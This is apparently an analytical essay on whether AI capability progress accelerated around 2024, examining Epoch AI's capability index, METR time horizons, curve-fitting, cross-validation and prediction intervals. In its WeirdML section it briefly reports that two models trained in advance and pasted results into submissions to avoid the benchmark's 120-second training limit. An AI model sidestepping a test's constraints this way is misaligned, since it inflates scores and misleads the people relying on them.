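Epoch AI observed that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the fitted break. Even the end of the break's 90% interval, 19 August, is more than three weeks before that release. If the fitted date is accurate, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

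The date may be early because of a requirement built into the method, which is that the two lines have to meet. Suppose that reasoning models brought a sudden jump of *J* points at a date *T*, and that growth was also faster from then on. If the later line is extended backwards, it meets the earlier one at

*T* − *J*/(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the slopes before and after. A method that cannot represent a jump will tend to place the break somewhere before *T*.

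Epoch AI's September 2026 fits give a rough size for the effect. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The slopes were 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, respectively. Extended backwards, the lines cross about seven months earlier, at the beginning of February 2024, although nothing notable happened to either group of models then. A fitted break in April 2024 is so compatible with a real change in September.

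One of the 17 points probably has the wrong date as well. The December 2025 data gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. In the later edition, Epoch AI lists two versions of the model, one from May with 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The earlier analysis seems to have credited the May release with the September version's results. If so, Gemini 1.5 Pro never held the record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it in June with a score of 130. Substituting Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone moves the best-fitting break to mid-May and raises the slope ratio to about 2.

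The data can also fit a break on 12 September 2024, the day the first reasoning models came out. Fixing *T* at that date gives slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 points a year, again a ratio of 1.85. The RSS rises from 138 to 159, but the fit has one parameter fewer because it doesn't search for the date. Its BIC is 46.5, slightly better than the April fit's 47.0. This comparison is slightly biased towards September, because people proposed that date after seeing the scores. Still, it shows that the evidence for a faster pace is much stronger than the evidence for when it began.

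Time-horizon data also leave the date of the break uncertain. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* placed the break between the start of 2023 and May 2024 in 90% of its reruns on reduced data. The two measures both show an acceleration, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that both come from a shared measurement artefact. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a change than it seems.

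### No curve among the candidates

Epoch AI compared its two-line fit only with a single straight line. It acknowledged that it had not tested smooth exponential growth in the scores and left that for later work. The acceleration could therefore have been gradual, since the search finds a best break date even when the scores follow a smooth curve. A gradual change would explain the 17-month uncertainty interval for the date, but so could a sudden change measured with 17 noisy points. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared the two-line fit with several curves by how well each predicted the scores of later models.

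## Which growth curve predicts later models best

A curve with enough parameters can fit past scores closely and still predict later ones badly. For its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI therefore fitted eight growth curves to the early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models.

### Four measures of capability

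The first measure is the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the data start in March 2022. The second is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.

The third is a mathematics index that combines MATH Level 5 (the hardest part of a set of school competition problems), FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Epoch AI applied the ECI's S-curve to individual questions, so each question has its own difficulty and steepness. It then rescaled the results using the ECI's two anchor models.

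The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one, the model has to write a program that learns to recognise a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise. In another, the program has to predict the results of beginners' chess games from the moves. The model gets five submissions per task and sees the program's accuracy and output after each of the first four. Each program has to finish within 120 seconds on a single graphics processor, and the best submission counts.

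As with the ECI, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for the highest possible accuracy on each task. On the chess task, for example, always guessing that White won gives about 50% accuracy.

The four measures are not independent, because the ECI uses scores from FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and WeirdML. Agreement among the four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures would be.

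### Eight curves

Epoch AI ordered its curves from slowest to fastest implied growth. In each formula, *t* is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | *y* = *a*₁ + *b*₁*t* for non-reasoning models, *y* = *a*₂ + *b*₂*t* for reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or *y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*) | Changes at most once, at *T* |
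| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* · ln *t*) | Rises by the same amount each time *t* doubles |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises slowly if *p* is near 1, faster if *p* is large |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*) | Multiplies by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Quadruples each time the period left until *t*₀ halves |

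The piecewise line is the form Epoch AI used to date the trend break to April 2024, and it includes a break only if adding one improves the BIC. If the hyperbola's slope is 14 points a year four years before the curve reaches infinity, it is 56 points a year two years before and 224 one year before.

Epoch AI did not allow the smooth curves to bend downward, so none of them can represent a gradual slowdown. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper arguing that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, fits METR's time horizons with a sigmoid, which rises ever faster up to an inflection point and then levels off. The paper places the inflection point in the past, whereas METR's own sigmoid fits had placed it far in the future. The early part of a sigmoid looks much like an exponential, so small differences in data or method can move the estimated inflection point a long way. Testing how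 well each curve predicts later models would be a fair way to compare the sigmoid with Epoch AI's eight curves.

### Forecasting with an expanding window

Epoch AI's test, expanding-window cross-validation, bases each prediction only on data that a forecaster would have had at the time. The analyst fits a curve to the data up to some date, predicts the scores that follow, and records the error. The analyst then adds the next observation and repeats the procedure until no data remain.

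A small example uses the highest ECI score at the start of each half-year, from the September 2026 edition of the index:

| Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jul 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126.2 | 126.2 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 162.5 |

We fit a single line and a quadratic to the first four values and predict the fifth, which is six months ahead. Then we add the fifth value, refit both curves and predict the sixth, and so on.

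| Data up to | Actual score six months later | Line predicts | Error | Quadratic predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 147.5 | 144.6 | −2.9 | 160.4 | +12.9 |
| July 2025 | 155.1 | 152.2 | −2.8 | 161.5 | +6.4 |
| January 2026 | 162.5 | 160.0 | −2.4 | 167.0 | +4.5 |
| Average size of error | | | 2.7 | | 8.0 |

The quadratic fits the first four values much more closely than the line does, with a typical distance of 0.6 points compared with 3.2, but its first forecast is almost 13 points too high. It fits closely because it bends upward to match the jump of late 2024, which makes its forecasts climb ever more steeply. This test counts only errors on later data, so a close fit to past values doesn't improve a curve's result. If the bend was a mistake, the error grows as the curve extends further ahead.

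However, the line's errors are some evidence of acceleration. All three forecasts are too low, and the fitted slope rises from 10.7 to 12.6 points a year as the window expands. A separate line through the reasoning models does slightly better, with errors of 2.7 and 1.7 points on the second and third forecasts. It cannot make the first forecast because the data up to January 2025 include only one reasoning model.

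Epoch AI's own test uses individual releases and daily values instead of one value per half-year. It starts when each curve has at least four or five observations to work with, which means January 2024 for the time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. In each window, Epoch AI calculates the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted − actual)²)

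Epoch AI did this for the next release alone and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, then averaged over the windows. It chose six months in advance as its main measure, because a shorter period would hardly count as forecasting and a longer one would leave too few windows. It also repeated the calculation with daily values interpolated between releases, so that a burst of new models would not dominate the average.

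Six months is still a short time for telling growth laws apart. Suppose again that the ECI is rising by 14 points a year, and that this slope either stays constant or doubles every year. After six months the two paths differ by only 1.4 points, which is less than the scatter among individual record models. In 2025, the 90% prediction interval around Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was six to seven points wide. If the trend holds, the next record should fall within that interval nine times out of ten.

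The two curves' twelve-month forecasts differ by about six points, but there are few of them. Even with six-month forecasts, only three windows fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping. Adding overlapping windows mostly retests the curves on the same progress.

### How stable is the ranking?

One lucky forecast can decide which curve ranks first. Suppose one curve's errors in four windows are 1, 3, 2 and 2 points, and another's are 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The first curve has the lower average error, 2.0 points against 2.25, but without the first window its average is higher, 2.3 against 1.7.

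Epoch AI checked whether the ranking depended on any single release by leaving out one release at a time and ranking the curves again. For daily data, it left out a continuous tenth of the series instead, because removing one day would change almost nothing. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined a set of "best-performing" curves. With 20 releases or fewer, one rerun is at least 5% of the total, so the set includes every curve that would have beaten the overall winner if one release had been missing. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and does not treat it as a formal statistical test.

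### Two separate lines forecast best

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index had sped up rather than followed a single line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the three measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, and their line was also roughly two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Epoch AI's later ECI slopes, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, have a ratio within that range.

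The split consists of straight lines, so it does not require the pace to keep rising. But on each of the three measures, several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The test therefore counts against a single line on these measures, but it does not show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, repeats the figure of a two- to threefold acceleration, but says that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller one. Epoch AI's earlier analysis is one example. It fitted two joined lines, the second 1.85 times as steep as the first.

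The split also has an advantage over the other curves because Epoch AI chose to group reasoning models separately after seeing how they performed. A forecaster would need to know about that grouping to use the split. When Epoch AI's first ECI window ended in June 2024, there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and Epoch AI does not explain how it scored the split in such early windows. The result is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

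### Faster progress without reasoning models

The split depends on which models count as reasoning models. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counted every later model as reasoning. This rule misclassifies a few models, including GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025 and does not write out long reasoning. Misclassifying GPT-4.1 did not affect the fitted lines, because that model never set a record.

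A harder problem is that, within the same few months, companies began using more computing power for each answer, did more reinforcement learning after the main training, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that its two groups do not separate these changes cleanly.

Some of the acceleration may also have started before any reasoning models came out. In the time-horizon data, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds several models without built-in reasoning on the faster trend. Similarly, the record ECI score among non-reasoning models rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The second rate is not far below the 14 points a year of the reasoning models.

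The earlier rate again depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score, and would be about 6 points a year if the true score were 122. Still, the non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up, which a single line fitted to all of them does not show. A slope ratio of two to three may therefore overstate how much of the acceleration was specific to reasoning models.

### Why WeirdML shows no acceleration

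On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons.

WeirdML tests models under unusual restrictions. They get five submissions and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under those conditions. An agentic version, in which models could explore the data and train on it freely before submitting anything, gives some idea of how much the restrictions matter. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 percentage points in this version, reaching 87.9%, while GPT-5.5 gained just over 3 points, reaching 88.3%.

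Those gains equal about ten and four index points, using the ECI's formula and WeirdML's steepness of 0.08 and ignoring the adjustment for guessing. Ten points is roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace, so the restrictions could conceal a lot. But some of the improvement may come from a workaround. On a few tasks, both models did the training in advance and pasted the result into the submission, avoiding the 120-second training limit. According to WeirdML, it is unclear whether this affected the scores much.

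The restrictions could hide an acceleration only if they held back later models more than earlier ones. The agentic version cannot show whether they do, because it covers only two models, released a week apart. Testing GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same freedom would be more informative, if those older models could use it.

Epoch AI's other explanation is a shortage of early data. WeirdML excludes models from before mid-2023, most of which could not take in enough text at once to attempt the tasks. It therefore has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models.

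*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis by the benchmark's creator, also finds no change of pace in 2024. The creator asked four language models to estimate how long a human AI researcher would need for each task, and used their estimates to calculate time horizons for ten record models. A single exponential with a doubling time of 4.8 months fits all ten well. Nobody has timed humans on these tasks. The creator personally estimated times for three of them, and the language models' estimates were about three to eight times higher. This affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. After the creator scaled the language models' estimates down to match, the doubling time was 5.7 months.

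The individual results show how little the early data can establish:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | 4 to 51 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 59 minutes to 3.5 hours |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 4.2 to 10.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 21.6 to 62.4 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 5.3 months. At that pace it would have reached about 2.8 hours by September 2024, but o1-preview, the first reasoning model, reached 6.2 hours. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 6.5 months. On these figures, it jumped with o1-preview but did not grow faster afterwards.

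However, the interval for GPT-4 alone allows an earlier doubling time of 2.5 to 10 months, so the later pace could be much slower or considerably faster than the earlier one. The creator also attaches little significance to the missing change of pace, because so few models predate the point where it would have occurred. Epoch AI's second explanation may therefore be sufficient without the first.

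WeirdML shows no acceleration, but its doubling time of about five months is already shorter than the seven months METR measured for its own tasks before 2024. If WeirdML horizons grew quickly from the start, a steady trend is compatible with fast progress today.

A third explanation is that changes in the tests could make steady progress look like acceleration. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index all rely on harder tests for newer models, and that these tests separate models more sharply than the older ones. WeirdML V2 uses the same tasks throughout, so Lewis treats it as a rough negative control, which should show no acceleration if the changing tests are the cause.

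WeirdML's straight line fits this idea and Epoch AI's explanations equally well. Lewis also sees a smaller change of slope in the mathematics index than in the ECI. This might reflect a smaller change in the tests, though Lewis admits that it could be wishful thinking. A few more benchmarks with fixed tasks and results from 2023 to 2026 would be a much better check than WeirdML alone.

### Mostly mathematics and programming

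Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming. AI companies have deliberately worked on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check many of the answers. Work that is harder to check, such as writing a persuasive essay, may not have sped up as much. Wiblin likewise thinks frequent feedback on success or failure is the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

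WeirdML does not fit this pattern neatly. Its tasks involve programming, and a computer scores every submission, yet it is the only measure that shows no acceleration. Automatic scoring evidently doesn't guarantee a visible speed-up. If Epoch AI's first explanation is right, the test also has to resemble the conditions in which companies train their models.

The ECI's breadth doesn't necessarily solve the problem, even though models rank similarly in different fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a field, only a little higher than the one across fields. But rank correlations compare the order of models, not the speed of progress. If every new model gained 15 points in mathematics and 5 in writing, the two rankings would be identical. Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which by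 itself produces high correlations.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering can't be used to detect a difference in pace either, because of how Epoch AI scales them. They do show that a record on the general index, the ECI, can reflect strength in one field more than another. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

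A direct test would repeat the comparison of curves on subjects outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI says it would like to do this, but few benchmarks can measure both the weak models of 2023 and the strong ones of today.

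## The record scores since the first reasoning models

Epoch AI updated its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models in September 2026, using the index as of September 1. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record and another to the ten models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, that set a record among non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. If the slower line had continued after GPT-4.5, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

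| Record model | Company | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | −0.7 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 | −0.4 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 | −0.3 |
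| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9 to 152.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | +0.3 |
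| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | +0.5 |

The line explains about 98% of the variation in these scores, but any series that climbs fairly steadily would give a high figure. The last column is more useful, because scores that followed an upward curve would tend to lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. The ten non-reasoning records show this pattern. GPT-4 lies 3 points above their line, the next five models lie below it, and the last four lie above it. Among the reasoning models, the scores alternate between above and below the line for most of the series. The last three are all above it, which is at most a weak sign of an upward curve.

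### Checking for a bend

A simple check for curvature is to compare the rate in the first half of the period with the rate in the second, and on this comparison the pace did not change. GPT-5's release, close to the middle of the period, divides the two halves. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the record rose by 13.4 points in 329 days, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 12.5 points in 306 days, or 14.9 points a year.

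If the slope had doubled every year, a curve through the scores of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 would rise by about 8 points a year at the start and about 26 at the end. It would put GPT-5 at 146 instead of 150.

Fitting a quadratic to all 13 scores uses more of the data. In the best fit, the slope increases by 2.6 points per year each year, but the 90% interval runs from a decrease of about 2 to an increase of about 7. The straight line has a slightly better BIC, by 1.2. To double every year, the slope would have had to increase by about 10 points per year each year, which is outside the interval. An increase of 7 is just inside it and would double a slope of 14 in two years. The scores up to June are therefore evidence against very rapid acceleration, but they are consistent with slower acceleration that would still be superexponential.

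The real uncertainty is larger, because the errors of these 13 models, ten of them from OpenAI, are probably not independent.

### How the choice of endpoints changes the rate

The agreement between 14.8 and 14.9 is partly luck. The records typically lie 1.2 points from the line, and scatter of that size would by itself make the rates of the two halves differ by about 3 points a year. Choosing a different model as the dividing point gives quite different results:

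| Dividing model | Rate from o1-mini to this model | Rate from this model to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 17.6 points a year | 13.4 points a year |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 14.6 points a year | 15.0 points a year |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.8 points a year | 18.2 points a year |

Progress slowed down if the series is split at o3, but sped up by more than 40% if it is split at GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro came two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher, which left it further from the trend line than any other model in the series. Because GPT-5 Pro is so far below the line, progress measured from it looks fast.

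Growth among more recent models can also look either accelerating or steady, depending on which two models are compared. Epoch AI has published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. One is 167, and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the other, 166. With a score of 167, the rate is about 16 points a year counted from GPT-5 and about 18 counted from GPT-5 Pro. With 166, the two rates are about 15 and 17.

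Mixing product lines also complicates the trend in record scores. Five of the 13 records belong to OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power for each answer than the standard versions. The Pro version was only 0.3 points ahead of the standard one for GPT-5, but it was 1.8 points ahead for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The standard versions improved by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while the Pro versions improved by 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. Both comparisons use scores from the same edition of the index.

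A line fitted to all the records depends less on any one model, although the first and last records still affect its slope the most.

### How Epoch AI built its prediction interval

Epoch AI also extended the line to 1 January 2027 to forecast the scores of later models, and added a 90% prediction interval for the next record.

The interval allows for uncertainty in the index itself and for the scatter of individual models' scores around the line. Epoch AI accounted for the uncertainty in the index by recalculating it from 500 bootstrap samples and fitting a new line to the records each time. The scatter would remain even if the line were estimated perfectly.

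For each of the 500 lines, Epoch AI calculated how likely the next record was to score no more than a given value *y* at date *t*. It then averaged the results:

probability = (1/500) · Σ *F*((*y* − *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ*t*)/*s*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the height and slope of line *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the typical distance of the records from it. *F* is the Student *t* distribution, which resembles a bell curve but gives more weight to large deviations. It suits small samples, where *s*ᵢ is uncertain. The interval runs from the value of *y* at which the probability is 5% to the value at which it is 95%.

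| Date | Line | 90% prediction interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 | 8.0 |
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 8.8 |
| 12 November 2026 | 168.0 | 164.5 to 174.0 | 9.6 |
| 1 January 2027 | 169.9 | 166.2 to 176.4 | 10.1 |

The interval widens as the 500 lines extend further ahead because their slopes differ. It also reaches further above the line than below it. In November, it extends 6 points above and 3.5 below.

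The anchors are one likely reason for this, because an error that shrinks the raw distance between them raises the highest scores more than an equal error in the other direction lowers them. For example, a model at 170 rises to 174.4 if the distance shrinks by 10%, but falls only to 166.4 if it grows by 10%.

Most of the width of Epoch AI's interval comes from uncertainty about the index. A standard prediction interval for 12 November that treats the 13 published scores as exact runs from about 165.5 to 170.5, roughly half the width of Epoch AI's. The wider interval is appropriate for a forecast, because Epoch AI will have recalculated the index by the time the next model appears. But once all the scores come from one new edition, errors that affect every model in the same way partly cancel out, so the wide interval makes it too easy for a model to count as "on trend".

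### GPT-6 Astra on the line

GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 or 167 fits the forecast well. It is one or two points above the line for 3 September and far from either end of the interval.

The small excess may come from an update to the index. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, but it scored 161.1 in the data Epoch AI used to fit the line. Lee scores Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding those 4 points to Sol's older score puts Astra at about 165, almost exactly on the line. Lee's scores are whole numbers, so this estimate could be off by a point in either direction.

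Recent models' scores had already risen over the summer. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, ProPakistani, a news site, reported an ECI of 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. In early July, Bogaart and colleagues announced 13 more benchmarks on Epoch AI's site, seven of which are used in the index, so the June and September scores are based partly on different tests. The gap between the two models was about one point in both editions of the index, so comparing them within either edition would have been safe. Subtracting GPT-5.5 Pro's June score from Claude Fable 5's September score would have given a gap of 2.5 points.

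### Claude Fable 5.2 at the edge of the interval

The most recent record is much further from the line. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives an ECI of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Epoch AI's newsletter and Globaia's dashboard of AI trends both give 174. Since 173.4 does not round to 174, the score probably changed slightly between updates.

On 12 November, the upper end of the prediction interval was 174.0, so Fable 5.2 is just inside it or at the edge. It is more than 5 points above the trend line, which does not reach 173.4 until the end of March 2027. If the straight-line trend holds, a given record has a 5% chance of landing above the interval. With three or four new records in one autumn, the chance that at least one would land above it is between 14% and 19%, assuming independent errors.

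Part of the excess may again come from changes to the index. If updates since September added another one or two points to the scores of recent models, as they did over the summer, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171.4 to 172.4 on the September scale. That is well inside Epoch AI's interval, but outside the narrower one calculated by treating the scores as exact. It is also still at least 3 points above the line, twice as far as any earlier reasoning model. The quadratic fitted to the scores up to June also gives a lower forecast, about 170 for mid-November.

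Globaia's dashboard gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, whereas Epoch AI's September edition has 126.2. The gap looks like more direct evidence of a large revision, but the dashboard may be using the March date with the score of the June 2023 version. Epoch AI lists that version separately, and it scored 121.9 in the same edition.

Even if the March model's score fell to 122, that would not show that the top of the scale had stretched. GPT-4 would then be 8 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 3.8. If an update had stretched every distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the same factor, Claude Fable 5 would now score almost 200. Its actual score is lower, so any revision of GPT-4 must have been mostly specific to that model. Such a revision would make the rise since 2023 look larger without changing the pace since 2024.

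### A comparison within the November edition

Comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-5 avoids most of these problems, because GPT-5 scores 150 in every edition. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 23.4 points in about 15 months, or 18 to 19 points a year. The estimated rate from o1-mini to GPT-5 is unlikely to have changed much between editions, because o1-mini scored 136.4 in the December 2025 edition and 136.6 in the September 2026 edition. Any o1-mini score between 136 and 137 gives a rate of 14 to 16 points a year.

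The same check that showed no change up to Claude Fable 5 now shows an increase of roughly a quarter. As before, the result depends heavily on the last model. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from the 3.6 points between Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Zvi puts in second place with 169.8. If Fable 5.2 had only matched that score, the rate since GPT-5 would be about 16 points a year, close to the earlier pace.

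Fable 5.2's lead also varies a lot between tests. In Anthropic's results, which Zvi lists, it scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, compared with 58.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. This doubles the odds of success. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 67.6% to Opus 5.5's 66.4%, which raises the odds by only 6%. On ProgramBench, it scored 85.6%, below Opus 5.5's 91.2%. A new model's ECI can therefore change noticeably as results from more benchmarks come in.

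Fable 5.2 also leads the Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at its highest setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60. This makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's high ECI is an accident of Epoch AI's method. But the Intelligence Index cannot be used to tell whether the pace has changed since 2023. According to Globaia, the index's fifth version re-scored only the newest models, which is why the dashboard switched to the ECI.

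OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second, behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. If the ECI ranks the models in the same order, GPT-6.2 Astra did not set a record.

Three earlier reasoning models were also more than a point above the line, and each time the next record gained less than the line did. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on o1 by 2.0 points while the line rose by 4.0. o3-pro improved on o3 by 0.5 points while the line rose by 2.1, and Claude Fable 5 improved on GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 while the line rose by 1.8. If Fable 5.2 is also only temporarily ahead of the same trend, the next few records should move back towards the line. If the trend has become steeper, they should stay well above the line or move further from it.

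## Whether the index's scale and benchmarks can show an acceleration

The increase in pace of roughly a quarter up to Claude Fable 5.2 shows faster progress only if an ECI point represents as much progress at 165 as at 140. If points near the top are smaller, steady progress adds more of them each year and appears as an upward curve instead of a straight line. Lewis raised this objection in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that the size of a point comes from the index's modelling choices and reveals little about the AI models themselves.

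### One set of scores on three scales

The S-curve in the index's formula converts benchmark scores into distances between models, so the distances depend on the choice of curve. Lewis compares this to IQ tests, whose designers traditionally rank people by score and spread the ranks over a bell curve. This makes the gap between 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145 by definition.

It is easy to rescale the ECI without changing the order of any two models. Let *u* = (*y* − 130)/20, which is 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 for GPT-5. Two alternative scales are

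stretched: *z* = 130 + 20 · (2^*u* − 1)

compressed: *z* = 130 + 20 · log₂(1 + *u*)

Both keep the two anchors at 130 and 150. The compressed scale works only for scores above 110, which covers every record since GPT-4.

| | Published ECI | Stretched | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 135.2 | 138.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 171.6 | 157.8 |
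| Points a year, o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Points a year, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 | 25.8 | 9.4 |

Across the same three models, progress is steady on the published scale, speeds up by 57% on the stretched scale and slows by 28% on the compressed scale.

Benchmark results alone cannot tell us which column is right. Write the new scale as *z* = *f*(*C*), where *f* is any increasing function. The index's formula becomes

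score = σ(*a*(*f*⁻¹(*z*) − *D*))

and it predicts exactly the same scores as before. The only difference is that the curves are no longer standard S-curves when we plot them against *z*. Preferring the published scale therefore means assuming that every benchmark, from chess puzzles to software engineering, follows an S-curve of the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. Lewis finds this doubtful, and notes that real benchmarks follow the S-shape to varying degrees. Without the assumption, the data fix only the order of the models.

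School testing has a similar problem. To measure how much children learn over several years, researchers join tests for different ages into one scale. According to Lewis, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down with age depending on how the tests are joined, and researchers have little basis for choosing between the results. These tests draw on hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, more data than the ECI, which had about 50 benchmarks and 200 models when Lewis wrote.

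Still, the choice among plausible curves may matter less than the table suggests. Lewis expects that replacing the S-curve with a cut-off straight line, which fits about as well, would change the gaps between neighbouring models but not the broad picture. In a reply to a reader named Charlie, Lewis also guessed that the 2024 speed-up would survive a different curve, and said that its disappearance would be much stronger evidence than its survival. Refitting the index with several curves and comparing the slope ratios would test this. The R² values that Ho and colleagues reported for the two curves can't test it, because they measure only overall fit.

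Another option is to measure a quantity with its own unit, such as hours or dollars, instead of general capability. "Superexponential" has a definite meaning for task length, although it is unclear whether each doubling represents the same amount of capability. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because people know why a doubling of unemployment would matter but not why an ECI of 300 would.

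### Why a sharp break survives rescaling

Some features of a trend do not depend on the scale. Suppose that *y* rises by *b*₁ points a year until a date *T* and by *b*₂ points a year afterwards, without a jump. Now replace *y* with *z* = *f*(*y*), where *f* is smooth and has a positive slope. By the chain rule,

d*z*/d*t* = *f*′(*y*) · d*y*/d*t*

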